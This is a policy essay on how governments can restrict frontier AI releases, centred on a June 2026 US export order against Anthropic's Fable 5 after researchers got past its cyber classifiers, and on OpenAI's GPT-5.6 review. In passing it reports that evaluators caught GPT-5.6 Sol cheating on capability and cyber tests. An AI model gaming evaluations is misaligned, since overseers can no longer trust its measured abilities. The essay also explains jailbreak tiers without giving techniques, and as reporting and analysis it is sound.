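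Export law is an awkward way to control AI models. It restricts foreigners, so in principle an American company could keep selling to Americans, but a company that cannot reliably tell its users' citizenship may have to switch a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Lawyers also dispute whether a person who only types questions into a hosted model has received an export. Export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has published, so they exclude most open models. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the largest closed models to the control list but exempted published weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

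Emergency powers are broader, but they also require a foreign connection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Presidents have used it mainly for sanctions, but the government has also used it to remove foreign software from the American market. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales of antivirus programs from the Russian company Kaspersky and barred the company from updating existing copies after a September deadline. Officials could try the same approach with a Chinese AI service.

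The foreign connection that the act requires is hard to find in an American model sold to Americans. The act also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and an AI developer could argue that a model's answers are information too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges will not interpret its general language as giving a president unlimited powers. Congress can end an emergency early, but the president can veto the resolution.

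The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly helps the government obtain what it needs for national defence. The government can use it to require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other orders, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Applied to AI, the act might force a developer to serve the military first or reserve computing capacity for government work. A ban on public release would be hard to justify under the act, which limits control over the civilian market to scarce materials. A finished model is not scarce in the ordinary sense, because its owner can copy it almost for free. Computing capacity is scarce, so an order that took over much of a developer's data centres could delay a launch even if it placed no restrictions on the model itself.

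Another part of the act lets the government demand information from industry. Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests, until Trump rescinded the order. Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers. Defence officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, during the contract dispute that led to the company's supply-chain designation. As of 10 July, Trump had not invoked the act over model releases, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

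The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure, access to a court and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the order, whichever law the president uses. These conditions would matter most for an export letter, which is the fastest of the three and the hardest for outsiders to see.

### Requests and contracts

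Officials who ask a company for help may never need to use a legal power. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before OpenAI limited the model at the administration's request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's case. In July the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Axios nonetheless concluded that AI companies, mindful of Anthropic's recent experience, needed to keep the government happy.

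Such a request leaves no order for a court to review and no standard to compare with the evidence. The company may be as constrained as it would be by an order, or it may have agreed because it shared the officials' worry. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the company has reasons to call the arrangement voluntary either way.

American law forbids some informal government pressure. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for the National Rifle Association in a case about a New York insurance regulator, holding that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A developer might adapt that argument if officials threatened it over what its model was allowed to discuss. But it would have to prove the threat, persuade a court that the release involved protected speech, and sue a government it hoped to work with for years.

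The government's spending adds to this pressure. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agencies that review new models are also important customers for them. TechTarget doubts that the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. Even if no official says so, these companies can infer that refusing a review might lose them sales.

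A buyer may reasonably refuse to use a product it has not tested. A published purchasing rule, like the one OpenAI proposes, applies to every seller and covers only the government's own use. But a private hint can affect whether anyone gets the model. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

Companies may also gain from the arrangement. Just Security advises readers to ask how the order gives power to industry and the White House together, instead of looking only for restrictions. Only developers inside the process hear the officials' concerns early and help choose the trusted partners.

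### A cabinet department for AI

Congress could give control over frontier AI releases to a permanent executive department. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, along with any system that has certain "precursor" traits. The bill had not become law by early December.

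The bill combines the strictest limits proposed in Congress with administration by a department, which gives the president a great deal of influence. The president normally nominates a department's secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the secretary at any time. This is less protection from dismissal than Sunstein would like for his AI commission. But a department would have its own budget and specialists, and Congress could question its secretary in public. Its work would be easier to follow than a review shared among several security officials.

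If Congress defined the forbidden traits in terms that engineers could test, the secretary would have little discretion and a court could check the secretary's decisions. If the definition were vague, the secretary could decide which company's model was lawful. A president who disliked the ban could also appoint a secretary who rarely found a violation. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

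### China's security assessments and filings

China has the longest experience of executive approval for public AI services. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people to carry out a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator. This requirement covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot. The rules exempt research and any system that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China.

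In practice, a company that builds a large model must complete the filing before it opens the service to the public. It submits its test results and documents to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them and passes them to Beijing. The process often takes months. On paper the filing looks like registration, because the older rules for filing algorithms, which the Interim Measures cite, let a company file within ten working days after its service starts.

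A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, gives an idea of the tests. The company had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The last requirement prevented a company from passing with a model that refused everything. Executive Order 14409 gives American developers no thresholds this clear.

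However, these numbers reflect a process designed chiefly to control what a service says to the public, and a model can pass it while being dangerously good at hacking. The first category of forbidden content concerns threats to "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system. Other categories cover discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights.

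The regulator publishes the names of approved services and the companies behind them. It had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model only has to register with the provincial office, and the regulator had recorded several hundred such registrations by the end of 2025. Executive approval can therefore handle many products, although most of them are far from the frontier. The lists omit failed applications and companies that never applied.

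Chinese law lets a company ask for an official decision to be reconsidered and sometimes sue the agency that made it. But the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which also directs internet policy, so a company has little chance of beating the regulator on a question the party cares about.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China's registration process turned into a licensing regime that lets the government veto AI products, and warns that the United States could follow the same path. It says an American administration that vetted models could also extract concessions, starting with sensible safety conditions and ending with limits on speech. The Chinese rules do show how a filing requirement can become an approval requirement while keeping its name. The prediction about the United States is weaker because American companies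 can bring free-speech claims before judges whom the president cannot dismiss, though this protects them only if they are willing to sue.

### The European Commission and its AI Office

The European Union's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines and these orders since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

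The Act does not require providers to get permission before releasing a model. A provider whose model meets the main threshold for "systemic risk", 10^25 training operations, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require third-party evaluations. The European definition of risk is broader than the American one and, according to CSIS, includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

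Alder, at 4 × 10^26 operations, would easily qualify. Northgate could still launch it in July without waiting for an answer. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model. If the Commission became concerned after the launch, it could demand documents and then evaluate Alder, through an API or with deeper access to its code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, which helps with a shortage of specialists, but their other work may create conflicts of interest.

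The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The test for restricting or recalling a model is looser: the step must be "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a formal dialogue in which the provider offers its own remedy, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

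The provider has a right to know the grounds for a measure and normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts it. In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt the measure first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can then challenge the measure in the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the measure, so a provider that wants to keep selling the model during the case must also persuade the judges to grant a suspension. A full judgment can take years, much longer than most models stay on sale.

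The AI Office does most of this work, but it is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency. The Act gives the powers to the Commission, which must entrust the tasks to the Office. The Office's experts can test a model and recommend a recall, but legally the decision belongs to the Commission, led by a president and one commissioner from each member country.

This makes the Office unlike both the FAA and the White House review. Its officials must act within the categories, procedures and penalties that the European Parliament and the member governments wrote into law. The commissioners may not take instructions from any national government. But the Commission also promotes European AI companies, proposes new legislation and negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. A commissioner could therefore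 want to delay action against an American model, or press harder for it, for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. The Commission would find it difficult to defend a poorly justified recall in court, but the law does much less to force it to act when a recall is justified but politically inconvenient.

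## The government interventions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two newest models for everyone. The department did not have to hear from Anthropic first, whereas the European Commission normally has to hear from a company before recalling its model. Before the end of the month, the White House also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and OpenAI agreed. June was the fullest test of executive control so far because officials used an order against one company and a request against another within two weeks.

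### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to prevent ordinary users from accessing Mythos's hacking capabilities.

The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful cyber work. Classifiers make mistakes, and some users trick them with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A more serious one unlocks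 a particular dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned that somebody probably would one day. No American agency had the power to clear or refuse a model, although CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, later described Fable 5 as one the government had "reviewed and cleared".

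Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration about it, according to ChinaTalk, a technology policy podcast. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

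The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind. The Associated Press described it as the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models, and noted that it came ten days after an executive order that promised voluntary review (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

People with no connection to the flaw also lost access. Britain's AI Security Institute was still testing the models when it was cut off. Some allied governments had come to rely on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government made a company disable a system that American allies relied on a week after Trump signed a memorandum saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American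 national security staff depend.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Commerce gave no public explanation, and the government's case reached the public mainly through David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, summarized it a few days later in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort. He also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls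 on latest AI models*).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described a much smaller problem. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic thought that if the government recalled every developer's models over such narrow flaws, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

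By 30 June Anthropic had more evidence and had revised its account slightly, acknowledging that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as a minor one that had only reached the safety margin.

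These comparisons are good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence about what somebody else might have obtained by building on the technique. Unlike Haiku 4.5, Fable 5 has Mythos-level hacking skills behind its safeguards, so an official could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still worry about the flaw in the filter. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of those skills and that outside experts kept looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. The published evidence favors Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. Nobody in the government has published anything to support Sacks's claim about a cyber weapon. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, wrote that the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate response.

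The charge of recklessness depends on what happened between Thursday's phone call and Friday's letter. In its statement, Anthropic does not say whether it refused a request to withdraw the model. If it refused, it may have had a decent reason, since officials were asking it to pull a product from hundreds of millions of people based on a spoken description. Officials who believed that a cyber weapon was publicly available also had a decent reason to act before they had prepared a written description.

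The two sides disagreed partly because they had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. The scale has a weakness in a dispute like this one, because it rates what a jailbreak has been shown to do, and the officials may have been worried about what it would do next.

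### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing agency, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they meant the old ones too, the department had acted over the failure of safeguards that its own experts thought highly of.

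On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a letter allowing a limited group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In the letter, which Axios quoted, he wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

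According to Lutnick's final letter, as reported by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

These conditions extend well beyond the flaw that prompted the order. The letter was about two models, but it left the department with a say over models that Anthropic had not yet built, and Lutnick did not define what change of circumstances would justify new controls. Anthropic also published a longer list of promises. It will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on hackers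 before publication. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic conceded because of the order.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein had to guess at the letter's legal basis because the text was not yet public, but thought that basis at least plausible on its face. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it was an "is informed" letter in which Commerce cited two provisions.

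One provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter, however, covered all foreigners, from Canadian programmers to Russian intelligence officers. Commerce also did not say which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a frontier model better, but Commerce would have had to show that the responsible departments had already identified the technology.

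Earlier letters to chip companies usually concerned particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said that using the power was not new but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Both provisions apply only to exports, and no court has decided whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad asks Fable 5 a question and reads the reply. The letter covered two kinds of transaction. The first was sending or taking the model out of the country, which hardly describes ordinary use of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

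The second was a "deemed export", which occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Whether a deemed export occurred therefore depends on what counts as a release. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A person chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not already cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a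 bill only to remove doubt about what the law covers.

The order was most legally defensible as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But as Rozenshtein pointed out, the employees it locked out might include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the flaw.

Commerce could defend the wider ban in two ways. One relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities elsewhere, then selling the answers gradually transfers the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not count giving a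 foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the laborious copying of a model should be treated differently.

Rozenshtein raised a better argument, based on what the model writes. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a user in another country, the user would plainly have received that information, so the difficulty about "release" would disappear. This argument also addresses the danger that officials said they feared. But it justifies a control on dangerous answers, and Commerce banned all answers, including those about contracts or cooking. To justify the wider ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.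 The letter does not support the argument, because it named the two models but did not identify particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone develop or use.

Anthropic had a defence in § 734.7, which exempts software that its owner has widely disseminated. This defence would have been hard to reconcile with the company's main argument, because Anthropic can hardly claim to have distributed a model that users never receive. Sanctions law would have given the government a stronger case on one point, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. However, that act protects informational materials, and the existing emergency order on communications technology deals with imports.

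### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but its developers include Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order would therefore have hurt Legion even if Anthropic had found a way to keep its American users connected.

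Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction suspending it in the meantime. Legion said the harm was "existential", because a company that falls behind while its competitors use better models may never catch up. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that a model's answers are informational materials. Anthropic took no part in the case and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

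Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. Its lawyers announced the outcome in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again, and the next company will not know whether the claim is lawful. Timing also limits judicial review of these orders. The first complaint came 11 days after the order began, and the order ended after 18 days. Courts rarely settle a new question of law in a week.

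### What OpenAI changed

Axios reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made the request to limit GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol, the strongest of three versions, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing a third as much text. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not put together a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "critical", the highest level on the company's cyber risk scale.

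OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 partners. Executives said in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that the company sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but they could not explain how officials chose. CAISI ran the tests, and OpenAI stationed engineers in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July.

Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). Quartz reported that federal reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, in discussions involving Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Neither side has published a list of the concerns.

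OpenAI's documents do not show whether the talks with officials changed the model's safeguards. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published at the launch, says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a weaker model. The tenfold figure does not compare Sol with the version OpenAI previewed in June, so it does not show that officials strengthened the safeguards. Some of the safety work was done before the talks ended. OpenAI announced on 26 June that it had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attempts to break the safeguards, and it gave the same figure in July.

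Outside evaluators were more open about what they found. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, caught Sol cheating on its tests so often that it did not trust its estimate of the model's abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of the institute's cyber tests, slightly less often than its predecessor. The public can read and dispute summaries of these results in the system card, but cannot do the same with the concerns that delayed the launch.

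### How the two companies fared

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced scrutiny over similar model capabilities, and CAISI tested both models. After OpenAI's restricted launch, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was no longer being singled out. But the government treated the two companies differently in important ways.

OpenAI spoke with the government before launching GPT-5.6. The public launch slipped by about two weeks, but OpenAI's chosen partners could use the model in the meantime. Anthropic received a government order after launching Fable 5 and had to withdraw the model from people who already relied on it. The dispute also left Anthropic with written conditions and the threat of new controls, whereas nobody has disclosed any continuing condition on GPT-5.6. When GPT-5.6 went on general sale, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was still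 available only to a narrow set of American organisations.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance and had been discussing the release since before the order against Anthropic, so a request had time to work. Nobody had reported a specific hole in Sol's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic had never offered it to the general public, so its narrower release is less surprising. GPT-5.5's continued sale throughout June is harder to explain, given Anthropic's finding that it could do everything in Amazon's report. In mid-June the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills.

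Many people suspected a grudge, because the administration and Anthropic were already fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His reaction does not show why Commerce acted, and the later request to OpenAI suggests that at least some officials were worried about the technology, whoever made it.

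The administration also described the OpenAI case in two ways. Before the limited launch, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source who spoke to Axios. At the public launch, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally correct, but it poorly describes a fortnight in which officials commented on the company's customer list.

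Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). According to Smillie, Altman also told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was understandable, fair and quick. The GPT-5.6 review was reasonably quick, but outsiders could not judge whether it was fair.

### The same facts under Anthropic's rules

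Two days before the order, Anthropic had published a plan for stopping dangerous models, under which an agency could act only on listed violations and would normally have to go to court. Suppose Congress had already enacted the stricter version of that plan and everything else had happened as it did.

| Step | June 2026 | Under Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Government, British and private testers examined Fable 5, and Anthropic summarised the results | An independent evaluator would also publish its own review |
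| Trigger | Amazon's report and a telephone call | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or evaluator |
| Evidence | Officials described it verbally, and the letter gave no details | System card, risk report and evaluator's review, with redactions |
| Decision | The Commerce Department, in about a day | A court, at the agency's request, perhaps after a provisional order |
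| Remedy | A ban on all foreign users of both models | A fine, a bar on further releases or, in extreme cases, restricted access |
| Rivals | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale | The same standard for equally capable models |
| Ending | The commerce secretary lifted the ban and could reimpose it | The developer corrects the problem, or a court rejects the agency's case |

Amazon's report would have counted as a tip. Amazon could not have served as the evaluator, because it has a financial interest in Anthropic. The agency could not have acted on a tip alone, so it would have passed the report to the evaluator, who would presumably have tried the same tasks on weaker models, as Anthropic did. If Haiku 4.5 produced the same code, the evaluator could hardly have found a significant risk of catastrophe. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Anthropic improved the classifier, Legion's Canadians would have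 kept working, and Britain's testers could have helped check the fix.

The proposal would probably not have affected Mythos 5, since the report concerned Fable's safeguards and the public could not use Mythos 5 anyway. Users' nationality would not have mattered either, because the proposal is about what a model can do and has no separate rule for foreign users.

If the hole in the filter had been a universal jailbreak, anyone who found it could have used the full hacking capabilities of Mythos. The evaluator would have received Amazon's report on Friday evening and needed until Wednesday to confirm it. The agency would have gone to court on Thursday, and the judge would have restricted the model the following Monday. Attackers would have had the best hacking tool in the world for ten days, compared with roughly one day under the procedure that Commerce used. In that case, the export letter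 would have been the better instrument despite its legal defects.

Court enforcement and limited discretion both guard against political abuse, but each causes a delay. Anthropic's provisional order would remove only the delay from the court. The agency would still need one of the listed violations before issuing the order, and there isn't one until Wednesday. Anthropic could switch the model off itself, and it has promised to begin emergency measures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the worst kind. The public would then depend on the company's judgement, which officials said in June they could not trust.

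Congress could close this gap by letting the agency issue a temporary order on its own written finding. The order would lapse after a few days unless the evaluator confirmed the danger, and it need not withdraw the whole model. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to an older model, so an official could have required Anthropic to send every cybersecurity question to that model over the weekend and leave the rest of the service running. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both proportionate remedies of this kind and a standard way to evaluate the risk.

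OpenAI's case exposes a different gap, because the agency would probably have had no ground to act before GPT-5.6 launched, as with Northgate's imaginary Alder. OpenAI could have released all three versions to the public on 26 June, before finishing the "many changes". If those changes were minor, users would have had the model two weeks sooner, but if they fixed a serious weakness, the public would have been exposed to it until an evaluator found it and a court acted.

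## Presidential influence over a regulator

President Trump could fire at will any of the senior officials who restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. If one of them had refused to act, he could have found someone more willing. A regulator with job security could have kept refusing, but voters would also have found such a regulator harder to remove. For about ninety years, Congress decided agency by agency whether to provide that security. On 29 June, the day before Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, the Supreme Court took away most of that choice.

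### The case for presidential control

The main argument for presidential control is that voters can hold one person responsible. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The U.S. Supreme Court relied on him in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), its June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Suppose a five-member AI commission clears a model that criminals then use to shut down a power grid. Each commissioner can blame the others, the president can blame the commission, and voters can't remove any of the five. If a cabinet secretary had cleared the model instead, the president would have to defend or replace the secretary.

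An agency that is independent of the president may still depend on other politicians. The Court quoted Elena Kagan, who wrote in 2001, before she became a justice, that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's influence over it. (Kagan nonetheless joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.) The senator who oversees an AI commission's budget might represent a state full of data centres, and most Americans could not vote for or against that senator.

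Presidents also have classified intelligence. American intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign government has stolen a model's weights or found a way past its safeguards. They report to the president, while an outside commission might hear about it late or without the details that make the report convincing. A president can also act within hours because no quorum or vote is needed, and in June the Commerce Department took about a day to act.

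Presidential control makes someone answerable to voters for AI releases only if the law also makes the decisions public. Voters cannot judge the review of GPT-5.6, for example, without knowing what worried the officials. They also choose a president only once every four years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and a president in a second term cannot run again.

The need for classified intelligence and fast action is a better argument for giving a regulator security clearances and emergency powers than for putting the president in charge of it. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already hold clearances, and the FAA can issue an emergency order without asking the White House. But the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 is an argument for presidential control. Two days after the second crash, the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, although China and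 the European Union had already done so. Trump announced the American grounding the next day. The FAA attributed its change of position to new evidence, including satellite data, so the president may not have caused it. Still, a president who can overrule a regulator may save lives when the regulator is wrong to hesitate.

### The case for insulation

Justice Sonia Sotomayor took the opposing view in her dissent in *Slaughter*, arguing that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good, not on who is "disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". Companies plan on decisions being made that way. A developer may begin a model under one president and release it under another, and it cannot design safeguards for a standard that changes with the election.

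Insulation also protects technical judgement. An evaluator may have to give a president an unwelcome finding, whether that a model is safe or that it isn't. In 1935 the Supreme Court said that an official who can be dismissed at will by another person can't be relied on to stay independent of that person. Even without a threat, knowing what happened to a predecessor may be enough to influence the official.

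Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority that presidents must be able to dismiss commissioners, but he worried about what would happen to a business "out of favor with the party in control of the White House". It might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution based on a third agency's regulations. An AI company is exposed to this because it needs government customers, export permission and merger approval, and would also need permission to release its models if Congress ever required that.

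Gorsuch was equally sceptical that insulated agencies had ever been neutral. William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case, was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race and had close ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated. Gorsuch also described how in 2025 the chairman of the traditionally independent Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters, saying the agency would have more work to do unless they acted over a late-night host's remarks. Sotomayor herself accepted that the FTC's priorities had changed from one president to the next, even when its commissioners had job security.

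Insulating a regulator from the president therefore does little to keep politics out of general policy, and voters might not want it to. It does more to protect a decision about a particular company, which a phone call from the White House could change without anyone outside knowing. A reasonable division would let the president influence published rules that apply to every developer, while technical officials with some protection decide whether a given model meets them. Since June, however, Congress has had much less freedom to provide that protection.

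### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

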